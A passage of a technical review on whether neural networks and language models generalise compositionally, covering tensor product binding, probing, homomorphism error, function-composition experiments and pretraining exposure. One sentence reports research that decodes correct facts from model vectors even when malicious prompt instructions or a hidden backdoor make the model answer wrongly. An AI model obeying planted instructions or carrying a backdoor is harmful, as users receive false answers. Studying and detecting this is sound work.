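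The third premise is aimed at networks that represent "John loves the girl" as a set of unrelated features, such as "John-agent" and "the-girl-patient". "John-agent" has no more in common with "John-patient" than with any other feature, so a network could have one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a symbol system, as a computer's circuits do. *Systematicity redux* presents a dilemma for anyone who offers networks as a rival theory of the mind, since the networks either fail to explain systematicity or merely implement symbols. Someone who thinks that language models learn and compose rules doesn't face this dilemma, because a transformer that had learned to implement a symbol system would support their view.

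### Parts that the whole does not contain

Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked a class of representations. Classical symbol systems depend on what van Gelder calls concatenative compositionality, in which a representation literally contains its parts, as the formula "(P&Q)" contains the symbol "P". A representation can instead be functionally compositional, which requires only general and reliable procedures for building it from its parts and for recovering them.

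His example is Gödel numbering, a way of turning formulas into numbers. If "not" has the number 3 and "P" has the number 5, then "not P" becomes:

$$2^3 \times 3^5 = 1944$$

The sequence 3, 5 can be encoded as the single number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factoring 1944 recovers the 3 and the 5 in order, as the exponents of 2 and 3, although neither digit appears in "1944". Van Gelder argues that vectors can likewise encode a structure without containing its parts, and that similar structures can have similar vectors, which gives a network systematic relationships to use.

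He also concedes that researchers had scarcely begun to build networks that process such vectors according to their structure. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued that common networks, as researchers then used them, couldn't demonstrate a strong form of systematicity, and that the distinction between the two kinds of compositionality wasn't the critical issue. The COGS results give Phillips some support, since a network that could in principle represent a phrase correctly may not learn to do so.

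### Binding words to roles

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) presents a specific method that Smolensky began developing in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The method describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each with a role.

The roles are necessary because adding word vectors loses their arrangement. Let "cat" be (2, 1) and "mat" be (1, 3). Their sum is (3, 4) for both "the cat on the mat" and "the mat on the cat". Smolensky's method gives each role a vector too. Here the head role, for the main noun, is (1, 0), and the modifier role is (1, 1). To bind a word to a role, multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗:

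$$\text{cat} \otimes \text{head} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{mat} \otimes \text{modifier} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The phrase is the sum of the two:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

"The mat on the cat" would give a different table, with 3 and 2 in the top row and 4 and 1 in the bottom row.

Recovering a word requires an unbinding vector for its role. Its product with that role's vector is 1, and its product with every other role's vector is 0. For the head role this is (1, −1), and for the modifier role it is (0, 1):

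$$M \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \text{cat}, \qquad M \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \text{mat}$$

Smolensky proves that recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so adding a role for the preposition "on" would require role vectors with at least three numbers.

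This answers the complaint about "John-agent". Each word and each role has a vector that stays the same in every combination. A network that has learned the vectors for "cat" and for the modifier role can therefore combine them without having seen "cat" used as a modifier.

### What nesting costs

In "the cat on the mat in the hall", suppose the hall is where the mat is. The filler of the modifier role is then a phrase, "the mat in the hall", which is already a table of four numbers. Binding it to the modifier role produces eight. With word vectors of 512 numbers and role vectors of two, a phrase with $n$ levels of PPs needs:

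$$512 \times 2^n$$

That is about 2.1 million numbers at depth 12. The code needs fewer numbers if only certain positions in the tree can ever be filled. For example, a chain of 12 PPs contains 13 nouns, and 13 independent roles would need 512 × 13 = 6,656 numbers. But a code with room for every position in a binary tree grows as fast as the formula above.

Smolensky also shows that, with suitable role vectors, one fixed linear operation extracts the left part of any tree and another extracts the right part, whatever those parts contain. A network could therefore reach deeper phrases by repeating these operations, as a recursive rule requires, although unlimited depth requires vectors of unlimited length.

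A transformer's vectors have a fixed length, so at some depth its roles have to overlap. If a network reads the table above with the head role's own vector, (1, 0), instead of the unbinding vector, it gets (3, 4), which is "cat" and "mat" mixed together. Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion. For role vectors with $N$ numbers pointing in random directions, he calculates that the average size of an intrusion from one role into another is about:

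$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi (N-1)}}$$

With $N = 100$, this is about 0.08 of the strength of the correct word, so at around 13 bindings the intrusions together are as strong as the correct word. The estimate is cautious because it adds the sizes of errors that would partly cancel. Other schemes, such as Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, compress each product back to the length of the original vectors. They too return only an approximate version of each part, because of the compression, and the network then has to match it to the nearest known word. Errors increase gradually as a phrase gets larger.

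### Tensor products in large language models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn such codes without having them built in. They describe each input as a set of words and roles, and then train a tensor-product formula to reproduce the network's own vector:

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

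Here $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the vectors for a filler and its role, and $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result. The researchers then replaced the original vector in the network with the formula's output. In seven large language models, including GPT-2 XL and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, this changed the models' behaviour little, if at all.

They also edited the vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject adjective role to the object adjective role. The network then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", which is good evidence that it uses the role information.

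McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the network has an unrelated vector for each pair of word and role, such as "John-agent". They fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. If the vectors were unrelated, the formula would have had no way to predict the one for this pair. However, the language model itself had surely read many sentences with "scientist" as the subject, so the result is evidence about how it encodes familiar combinations, not about whether it can handle new ones.

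Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the same kind of formula to sentences like "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. It explained more than 90% of the variation in the vectors of three embedding models, which are trained to summarise texts as vectors. It also explained more than 60% of the variation in the vectors of three large language models at the full stop.

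A good fit of this kind isn't enough to favour tensor products, because a sum of separate, unrelated vectors, one for each word-role pair, has more freedom and could fit at least as well. The test with "scientist" is therefore more informative. The subject is also always the second word in these sentences and the object always the sixth, so the roles could be places in a sequence, as in a flat solution, rather than positions in a tree.

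### Distances, tree projections and binding vectors

Other researchers have looked for trees more directly. According to Graichen and colleagues, probing became very popular after John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced their structural probe in 2019. The probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes distances between word vectors match distances in the parse tree:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j$$

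In the parse tree of "The cat on the mat froze", "cat" is one link away from "froze", while "mat" is next to the verb in the sentence but two links away in the tree, by way of "cat". Hewitt and Manning trained a probe on parsed sentences and found that the distances it measured between BERT's word vectors fitted parse trees well. Because they didn't intervene on the model, this shows that the vectors contain information about the tree, but not that BERT uses it.

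Shikhar Murty and colleagues introduced tree projections in 2022, which need no parsed sentences. If a transformer builds "the cat on the mat" as a unit, its vector for the phrase should depend little on the surrounding words. The method compares the phrase's vector in the full sentence with the vector the transformer produces when it can attend only to the phrase. It then searches for the tree whose phrase vectors change least. Transformers became more tree-like during training, and the more tree-like ones generalised better. This is again a correlation, since the study did not intervene on the tree structure. The group's later work on question formation found that even models that failed the test had nearly correct trees.

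Research on entity binding does include interventions. Given a text about a green square and a blue circle, a model has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), which tests role-filler binding in language models, cites a 2024 paper on this problem by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, *How do language models bind entities in context?* They found that sufficiently large models attach matching vectors, called binding IDs, to an entity and its attribute. Changing these vectors changed which attribute the model assigned to which entity, so the model uses them. But a binding ID can work like a matching label on two items, which doesn't require the model to build a phrase, such as "green square", that can become part of a larger one.

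### Homomorphism error

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, propose a measure of how compositional a model's vectors are. It adapts Montague's formal version of the principle of compositionality by putting the model's vectors in the place of meanings. Let $\Phi(e)$ be the vector for an expression $e$, and let $\star$ be a small learned function that combines vectors. The homomorphism error is the average distance between the vector for a whole expression and the vector predicted from its parts:

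$$\mathrm{HE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,d\big(\Phi(e_1 \circ e_2),\ \Phi(e_1) \star \Phi(e_2)\big)\big]$$

For the commands in their experiments, they measure one error for modifiers ("jump twice") and another for connectors ("look then walk"). They compute each error as a squared distance and average it over three kinds of combining function, ranging from a linear map to a small neural network.

An and Du trained small decoder-only transformers on artificial commands similar to SCAN's. Most of the training sets had commands with up to two actions, and the test commands had 5 to 12. In the main experiment, they added up to 15 meaningless words such as "foo" to the training commands. As they added more, accuracy on the clean test commands fell from about 47% to 42%, while the modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. In a curve fitted to these results, the modifier error accounts for 73% of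 the variation in accuracy between noise levels ($R^2 = 0.73$).

This result is modest because the accuracy being predicted varies by only about five percentage points. The added words may lower accuracy and raise the error independently, in which case the error would be little more than an indirect measure of noise. The connector error also hardly changed, although longer test commands depend heavily on connectors.

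The other experiments are inconclusive. Changing the number of layers from one to ten had little effect on accuracy or error. Models trained only on single actions had a higher modifier error (0.015 to 0.018, compared with 0.005 to 0.007) and lower accuracy. But their training data contained no connectors, which is enough to explain the lower accuracy.

To test whether reducing the modifier error helps, An and Du added the error at two layers to the training loss. They trained models with and without this penalty, from the same five random starting points and at the same noise levels. The penalty reduced the modifier error ($p = 0.00011$) and raised accuracy ($p = 0.023$). They plot the changes but don't state the average gain, which the p-value doesn't measure.

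It is also doubtful that the penalty teaches composition. Its target for "jump twice" is the average of the vectors for the two words:

$$h_{\text{jump twice}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(h_{\text{jump}} + h_{\text{twice}})$$

The combining function receives both vectors, so it can reach zero error by averaging them, even if the model has learned nothing. With the vectors from the earlier example, (2, 1) and (1, 3), it only has to output (1.5, 2). The modifier error is a less trivial measure, because its function receives only the vector for "jump". But the target is still an average over words, not something the model has computed for the phrase as a unit.

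If the penalty improves accuracy, the reason may have little to do with composition. For example, squared distances shrink when all the vectors get smaller, so the penalty may act partly as a general limit on vector size. Comparing it with an ordinary penalty on vector size would test this. A better version of the measure would take the target from a position where the model has already read the whole phrase, and test the combining function on pairs of words it wasn't fitted to.

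### Why a good representation may not help

The table for "the cat on the mat" contains everything needed to work out what froze in "the cat on the mat froze". But if the part of the network that interprets the verb applied the unbinding vector for the modifier role, it would retrieve "mat" instead of "cat". The model would then make an attraction error even though its representation of the phrase is correct.

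Zhang and McCoy point out that a linear probe does the same thing as unbinding, since both multiply the network's vector by fixed weights to extract one piece of information. The experimenter finds the probe's weights by training it on correct answers, but the network has to learn its own, and its training may never have required it to do so for a subject with a prepositional phrase. For example, Yao and Koller found phrase structure in BART's encoder that its decoder failed to use.

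The same gap between what probes recover and how models behave appears across the literature. Graichen and colleagues found that 85% of 147 studies with probes recovered syntactic information, with no substantial differences between grammatical phenomena. But models' scores did differ between phenomena on BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. The median score was over 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for argument structure, which covers the objects and other phrases that a verb allows. Graichen and colleagues cite Ananth Agarwal and colleagues' *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), which reports that probing for syntax fails to explain how well models do on targeted tests of syntax.

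In a 2025 paper, Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used a model's binding information to decode statements such as "Greg is a nurse" from its vectors. The decoded statements remained correct even when malicious instructions in the prompt, a hidden backdoor or gender bias led the model to give wrong answers about a text.

### How to tell the remaining schemes apart

The "scientist" result makes a separate vector for every word-role pair unlikely in large pretrained models. At least three other schemes fit the evidence:

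| Scheme | How it represents "the cat on the mat" | What it predicts for deeper phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed slots | Each word is bound to a place in a familiar pattern | Each new level needs a new slot |
| Recursive roles | The phrase has its own vector, which can fill a role in a larger phrase | The same operation works at every level |
| Links between words | Matching vectors connect "cat" and "mat", and no vector stands for the whole phrase | Each new level adds a link |

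Researchers could test whether a model uses recursive roles, fixed slots or links by fitting an edit to simple phrases and applying it to complex ones. They would first find the edit that replaces "the mat" with "the box" in the model's vector for "the cat on the mat". They would then use the same kind of edit to insert "the mat in the hall". If the model behaved as if it had read "the cat on the mat in the hall", even though they had fitted the edit only to simple noun phrases, that would be strong evidence for recursive roles. If the model uses fixed slots, the edit should fail because there is no slot for "hall". If it uses links, changing a single phrase vector should have little effect, but changing the link between "mat" and "hall" should change what the model treats as being in the hall.

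This experiment would be most informative on transformers trained from scratch on data in which no subject contains a prepositional phrase, since pretrained models have already read many sentences with such subjects. Researchers could take the vector for "the cat on the mat" from a sentence where the phrase is the object and insert it as the subject of "froze". If a model that normally fails on "The cat on the mat froze" then gave the right answer, it would have a phrase representation that works in both positions but would normally fail to build it before the verb. If the model still identified the mat as the thing that froze, either the representation would work only in object position or the part of the model that interprets the verb would be unable to use it.

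## When can a model recombine functions it has learned?

A transformer can usually apply familiar functions in a new order if it writes out each step's result. If it has to give the final answer straight away, it often fails, unless the new sequence does the same thing as one from training or the functions can act independently of one another. Either way, the training data must include each function in enough different combinations.

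A big advantage of experiments on functions over experiments on phrases is that researchers can list every possible combination, check what each one does, and choose exactly which ones a model sees in training.

### Direct and step-by-step models

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of functions that change strings of letters. Each prompt names the functions in order and then gives the string. A direct model learns to write only the final result, while a step-by-step model also learns to write the intermediate results. In this shortened example, "shift" replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet and "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order:

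```
functions        shift, sort
input            dog
direct           ehp
step by step     eph, ehp
```

The experiments used two sets of six functions. One set contains random one-to-one mappings, each of which replaces every letter according to its own fixed table. The other contains shift, sort, filter (which keeps only the vowels), mode (which returns the most frequent letter), concatenate (which joins two strings) and union (which joins them and drops repeated letters).

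Six functions can be applied once each in 720 different orders. Pruthi and colleagues trained models on 576 of these orders and tested them on the other 144. For sequences of two functions, they trained on 24 and tested on the other 6.

With the random mappings, direct models got 0% of the new sequences right at every length from two to six, although they got 90% to 100% of new strings right on the training sequences. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on new sequences of the length they had trained on. Direct models with 12 layers instead of three also failed, so the failure probably wasn't caused by having too few layers.

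With the other set of functions, direct models did much better, especially on longer sequences. Pruthi and colleagues argue that most of this success didn't come from combining functions.

### Composition equivalence

Two sequences of functions, $F$ and $F'$, are composition equivalent on a set of inputs if $F(x) = F'(x)$ for every input $x$ in the set. Shifting "dog" and then sorting it gives "ehp", and so does sorting first. The order matters only when the string contains a "z", which shift turns into "a". For example, "zip" becomes "ajq" if shifted first and "jqa" if sorted first. About 77% of strings of six different letters have no "z", so a direct model that has learned "shift, sort" as a single function, and ignores the order of the names, would get "sort, shift" right on that share of them.

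To measure how much such overlap matters, Pruthi and colleagues ran the six-function sequences on 1,000 random inputs. They linked any two sequences whose results matched on at least 1% of the inputs, and put linked sequences in the same equivalence class. Then they varied how many test sequences had a classmate in the training data. Direct models got 4% right when none did and 70% when all did. (Another set of runs in the same paper gives 0.4% and 78%.)

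The low threshold makes a large difference. These are the direct models' accuracies in per cent when two sequences need more matching results to count as equivalent:

| Matching results required | No classmates in training | All have classmates in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 70 |
| 25% | 8 | 73 |
| 50% | 28 | 84 |
| 75% | 68 | 88 |
| 95% | 84 | 91 |

Under the strictest definition of equivalence, a model scores 84% on sequences that have no equivalent in training. However, many of these sequences have a near-equivalent in training, which the definition does not count.

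A weakness of this experiment is that sequences in the same class also tend to end with the same functions. In one class, for example, most sequences end with union followed by concatenate. Withholding a whole class removes such endings from training, which may explain some of the drop to 4%.

A second experiment largely avoids the problem. Pruthi and colleagues added an identity function, which leaves the string unchanged, to the six random mappings. The identity function can go in any of seven positions without affecting the result, so the 5,040 possible sequences form 720 classes of seven. Accuracy again rose with the share of classes common to training and test. But the models needed to see four or five of the seven versions in training before they could handle the others. A model that had learned that the identity function does nothing should need far fewer.

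Equivalence can also create shortcuts for models that work step by step. With functions like sort and filter, these models sometimes wrote wrong intermediate results and still reached the right answer. With the random mappings, which offer no such shortcuts, the final answer was right exactly as often as all the steps were.

### What counts as an unseen combination?

Most benchmarks count a combination of functions as unseen if that sequence doesn't occur in training. Pruthi and colleagues propose a stricter definition: the combination must also change the input in a way that no training sequence does. Otherwise, a high score may show only that the model has recognised an old function under a new description.

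Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of five random mappings. Each of the five places had four mappings of its own plus the identity function, which makes $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible sequences. After training on about 100 of them, models that wrote out each intermediate result handled nearly all the rest. Models that gave only the final output failed to generalise even after training on 2,000.

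Those direct models still scored well above zero. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that this is because the averages included training sequences and because the identity function made some sequences equivalent. The first reason is convincing, since a model that had memorised 2,000 of the 3,125 sequences would score 64% without recombining anything. The second doesn't fit this experiment. Each position has its own mappings, so moving the identity function changes which mappings apply, and no two of the 3,125 sequences are equivalent.

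Another of Ramesh and colleagues' experiments is a problem for the claim that direct models can't produce new functions at all. They paired 25 mappings, which replace symbols, with 25 permutations, which move symbols to other places. After training on 250 of the 625 pairs, direct models could handle the rest. Every pair is a different function, so composition equivalence can't explain this. (Some pairs agree on strings with repeated symbols, but far too rarely to account for the result.)

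This is probably because replacing symbols and moving them can happen in either order. Attention can move the symbols while the feed-forward networks replace them, whichever replacement and move are paired. Two mappings in a row are harder because the second needs the result of the first. Ramesh and colleagues point out that if a network applies $F$ in an early layer and $G$ in a later one, it can compute $G(F(x))$ but not $F(G(x))$, unless it also learns a second copy of $F$ or $G$ in another layer. The networks that learned addition twice in Csordás and colleagues' experiment had a similar duplication.

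A step-by-step model needs only one copy of each function, because each result it writes becomes input for the same layers. Ramesh and colleagues found that even a one-layer transformer could do the task this way. Its attention located the next function's name and the current symbol, and its feed-forward network applied the function.

### Module coverage

Pruthi and colleagues call the functions modules, and module coverage is the extent to which training shows each one in the same places and next to the same neighbours as the test does. For sequences of $k$ functions, they measure the mismatch in places with:

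$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i} P_{\text{test}}(T_j = t_i) \ln \frac{P_{\text{test}}(T_j = t_i)}{P_{\text{train}}(T_j = t_i)}$$

Here $T_j$ is the function in place $j$, and $t_i$ runs through the available functions. Suppose there are two places and two functions, sort and shift. Sort comes first in 75% of training sequences and 25% of test sequences, while the second place is evenly split in both. The first place contributes

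$$0.25 \ln \frac{0.25}{0.75} + 0.75 \ln \frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 0.55$$

and the second contributes 0, so $D_{\text{pos}}$ is about 0.27. If shift never came first in training, the value would be infinite.

As the mismatch grew, accuracy fell for both direct and step-by-step models. Skewing the training data also reduced the number of different sequences, from 360 to as few as 50. When Pruthi and colleagues controlled for this, the effect of the mismatch shrank for functions like sort and filter but didn't disappear.

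Step-by-step models also did worse on sequences much shorter or longer than those in training. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mainly to coverage, because they filled the empty places with identity functions, which changed where the other functions occurred.

### Equivalent programs in Llama3-8B

To look for the same effect in a pretrained model, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of computer programs. They chose nine problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, each with six programs that solve it in different ways. They then added four of each problem's six programs to the training data for none, five or all nine of the problems.

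Accuracy improved substantially as more problems had equivalent programs in training, but only slightly on problems without them. The pattern was the same when random strings replaced the function names, so the model wasn't just linking names to answers.

This fits composition equivalence, but it is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. Programs for the same problem may also share steps, which could be another reason that training on four of them helps with the others. Some programs used different libraries, and Pruthi and colleagues couldn't control the programs' length or module coverage. Performance on a few problems, such as "minLength", improved without any equivalent programs in training. The researchers accept that equivalence may not be the only cause.

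### Connected support

A model that has seen every module in training can't always recombine them. In *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) studied modules that are sets of network weights. A "teacher" network adds a few of these sets together to get the weights for each task, and a "student" network has to learn the tasks from examples.

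Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student has seen every module but can still fail to combine 1 with 6, because the order in which a network stores its hidden units is arbitrary. The training tasks require modules 1, 2 and 3 to share an order, and likewise 4, 5 and 6, but no task aligns the two groups.

For example, module 1 might contribute 5 to the teacher's first hidden unit, and module 6 might contribute −5 to the same unit, for a total of 0. If the student stores the second group in a different order, it may add the −5 to another unit and leave 5 in the first. A training task that combines modules 3 and 4 prevents this. Schug and colleagues call this condition connected support. They prove that a student can handle every combination if it fits such tasks perfectly. The number of training tasks needed grows only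 in proportion to the number of modules. The proof assumes unlimited examples of each task and a student of the same size as the teacher.

In experiments by Schug and colleagues, hypernetworks (networks that generate another network's weights) generalised to new combinations, but two standard designs without separate modules didn't. A slightly oversized student network learned better, but a much larger one recovered the modules less accurately when tasks came from a discrete set. Accuracy also fell when test tasks combined more modules than the training tasks did.

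### Does scale help?

Later work by two of the same researchers gave a more favourable result for ordinary networks. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained plain feed-forward networks on tasks of the same kind. With enough training tasks, larger networks generalised better. For tasks that combined up to three of 16 modules, their outputs on new combinations accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct answers. This held for all six ways of describing the task to the network, from a list of modules to a set of examples.

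Schug and colleagues found that ordinary designs failed and that too much extra size hurt performance. But their learners had to work out each task from limited data, while Redhardt and colleagues mostly gave the network a full description of the task and a constant supply of new examples. Both studies found that connected support matters. Redhardt and colleagues also found that performance dropped when a few modules were rare in training, but not when a few were especially common.

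Two other results count against relying on size or architecture alone. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that in image recognition, a greater variety of combinations helped but more data alone didn't. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) reports that hypernetworks got almost no answers exactly right on new combinations of transformations in ARC-1D, a set of puzzles.

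Redhardt and colleagues' networks give only final answers, and their definition of a task requires every combination of modules to be a different function. So this is another case in which direct models recombine modules to produce something new. But the modules are added together, and none needs another's result as its input, so the networks avoid the difficulty that made direct models fail on chains of mappings.

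### The coverage principle

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, kept the functions fixed and varied the inputs. In their simplest task, a model reads three tokens and predicts a fourth:

$$t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$$

Both functions are random tables, and a direct model never receives the intermediate result. Suppose the pairs "a b" and "c d" lead to the same answer whenever the same third token follows them in training. A learner can then treat the pairs as interchangeable and infer the answer to "c d e" from the answer to "a b e". The coverage of a training set consists of every input that such substitutions can reach. The interchangeable pairs resemble the synonyms in the Random Hierarchy Model.

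Accuracy outside the coverage stayed at chance, about one in 50 with 50 possible tokens. Within the coverage, success depended on how often the training data showed that two pairs were interchangeable. If one shared context counted as enough evidence, 5,000 training examples put every test input within the coverage, but the models needed about 20,000 for complete success.

For $n$ possible tokens and a learner that needs $k$ shared contexts, Chang and colleagues prove that the number of examples required grows roughly as:

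$$N \sim n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for two shared contexts. So doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as many examples, while the number of possible inputs increases eightfold. The exponent was the same in models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Redhardt and colleagues' finding that larger networks help is compatible with this, because they measured how well networks of different sizes do with enough data, whereas Chang and colleagues measured how the amount of data needed grows with the task. The findings would conflict only if larger networks had also needed fewer combinations as the task grew.

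Chang and colleagues' direct models pass the result of one function to another. Their task is easier than the one on which Pruthi and colleagues' models failed, because $f_1$ always comes before $f_2$. A network can therefore learn each function once, with $f_1$ in earlier layers than $f_2$.

Writing out intermediate results reduced the data needed, lowering the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76 in a three-step task, but did not fully solve what Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity. This problem arises when $x_2$ affects the answer both directly and through $f_1$. Two pairs are then interchangeable only if they have the same $x_2$, so the models learned a separate version of each intermediate result for each $x_2$. Even with nearly every possible combination in training, models that answered directly did not generalise fully in the usual training time.

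### How attention heads work together

A layer can use an earlier layer's result only if it can read the form in which that result was written. The best-known example in transformers is an induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "wug dax" and later "wug" again. A head in an early layer adds information about the preceding word to the vector for "dax". The induction head, in a later layer, uses this information to find "dax" and predict it after the second "wug".

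If the early head writes $Ax$, where $x$ is the vector for "wug", and the later head reads with a matrix $B$, the later head receives $BAx$. This is zero if $B$ maps the directions in which $A$ writes to zero. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2025) propose that early and later layers are connected by a shared subspace, meaning a set of directions that both use. They call this the common bridge representation hypothesis. In their studies of training, they found that models learn rules by composing two attention layers in this way, and can then apply the rules to data unlike the training data.

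This explains how a rule can apply to an invented word, because the two heads only need to match "wug" with "wug", without representing its meaning. It is closer to lexical than to structural generalisation, since the pattern stays the same. *Circuit explained* describes a similar limitation in a small transformer, whose circuit applies functions to new arguments by rerouting tokens, without representing what the functions mean.

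*Function Induction and Task Generalization* studies pretrained models on a task that requires two operations in sequence. Given examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, a model has to continue with 3+3=7 by adding the numbers and then adding one. The paper identifies a mechanism behind the models' success. So pretrained models can sometimes apply one function to another's result without writing the first result down, although both functions here are extremely familiar.

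### Reusable modules in reasoning

Large language models often write out their reasoning step by step. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn to recombine these steps. They distinguished skills, such as sorting a string, from routing, which means choosing which earlier result a step uses. They trained models mainly on three-step problems and tested them on new combinations, including some with four steps.

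Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own solutions and gets a reward for correct ones. If a skill nearly always occurs with the same routing in the worked solutions, the model can learn the two as a single unit. Reinforcement learning can separate them, because the model also tries other combinations and gets a reward for those that work.

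Let $E$ be a particular choice, such as reusing the first result in the third step, and let $\Delta$ be the difference in success rate between solutions with and without it. The choice is more common among correct solutions than among all solutions by:

$$P(E \mid \text{correct}) - P(E) = \frac{P(E)\,(1 - P(E))\,\Delta}{P(\text{correct})}$$

Suppose a model makes a particular choice in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds 60% of the time with it and 20% without it. Its overall success rate is 24%, and the choice occurs in 25% of its correct solutions, so rewarding correct solutions encourages the choice. If the model never makes the choice, none of its correct solutions contain it and the reward can't encourage it. This is why Kong and colleagues recommend that the worked solutions cover every skill and kind of routing, and that reinforcement learning concentrate on new combinations.

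Their experiments support this advice. When they withheld a skill or a kind of routing from reinforcement learning, practising combinations that contained it repaired the damage, but practising it alone didn't. Ramesh and colleagues likewise found that step-by-step models trained only on single functions couldn't combine them. A model apparently has to learn to combine parts as well as learn each one. Both results come from the models' answers, so they don't show that a skill has its own set of weights.

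### From functions to nested phrases

Some nested phrases are sequences of functions. To say who "the sister of the doctor of the king" is, a model has to find the king's doctor and then the doctor's sister. "The doctor of the sister of the king" needs the same two lookups in the opposite order. A direct model that has learned each lookup in only one layer would get only one of these phrases right.

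COGS is easier than a chain of mappings because a model can handle each preposition separately, as Bruns's program shows, and never has to compute a hidden result and pass it on. The failure of direct models on such chains therefore doesn't explain why small transformers fail on deeper prepositional phrases (PPs).

The prompts in these experiments also name the functions in order, whereas a sentence doesn't come with its structure marked. Most of the experiments don't test recursion either. Pruthi and colleagues' sequences use each mapping only once, and Chang and colleagues deliberately made $f_1$ and $f_2$ different. The closest case is a version of Ramesh and colleagues' task in which the same mappings could occur in all five places. Step-by-step models generalised well there too, but the task was still limited to five places.

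Composition equivalence has a clearer parallel in COGS. Wu and colleagues' transformer did much better on the object-to-subject PP test when the formulas in its training data gave participial phrases the same label as PPs. The test sentences were new strings of words, but the model's training had already covered the operations they required.

Module coverage fits the results of the object-to-subject PP test less well. A measure like $D_{\text{pos}}$ would be infinite for this test even with Moisio and colleagues' most varied training data, yet accuracy rose sharply as type diversity increased. A measure that treats each construction separately can't predict this kind of transfer between constructions.

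## What else could explain generalisation in large language models?

Large pretrained models interpret most new sentences correctly, and composed rules are only one possible reason. The sentences may be less new than they look. The models may also rely on similar words they remember, on a huge number of specific constructions, or on many weak heuristics combined. Exposure during pretraining has clearly inflated some scores on lexical generalisation, and analogy predicts one model's choice of suffixes slightly better than rules do. There is little direct evidence that any of these alternatives explains how models interpret nested phrases.

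### Exposure during pretraining

COGS excludes sentences with "hedgehog" as an object from its training data, so that use is new to a model trained only on COGS. But T5 was pretrained on about a trillion tokens of web text, which must include many sentences in which somebody sees or feeds a hedgehog. As with composition equivalence, an example can be missing from the training set without requiring the model to do anything new.

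Psychologists avoid this problem by inventing words. A child who says that two of a creature called a "wug" are "wugs" can't be remembering the plural, whereas a child who says "slugs" might be. In 2022, researchers applied the same idea to COGS. They replaced the words it tests with strings like "bahufowu", which don't occur in T5's pretraining text, or with completely new tokens, whose vectors the model had to learn from COGS. They then fine-tuned T5-Base and compared new sentences that used each word as in training with sentences that used it in a new way. These are the accuracies in per cent:

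| Tested words | Familiar use | New use |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Invented strings | 70–78 | 74–80 |
| New tokens, random starting vectors | 79.3 | 36.8 |
| New tokens, starting from an average of known words | 37.9 | 7.0 |

The original score therefore overstated generalisation. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirms the pattern, finding that replacing the words sharply reduced the scores of pretrained models but not those of models without pretraining.

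Defenders of rules have a good reply to the results with invented strings, though. T5 did worse with these strings than with real words, but no worse when the strings appeared in a new use than in a familiar one. The drop therefore seems to come from handling unfamiliar words rather than from recombining them.

The results with new tokens don't fit this reply. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell by more than 40 points when the tokens were used in a new way, although the models had learned every training example with them. A rule for all nouns shouldn't depend on where a noun's vector started. T5-Small even did worse with pretraining, scoring 28% on the whole generalisation set, compared with 75% without it. Perhaps pretraining leads a network to apply its grammar only to vectors that resemble those of known words.

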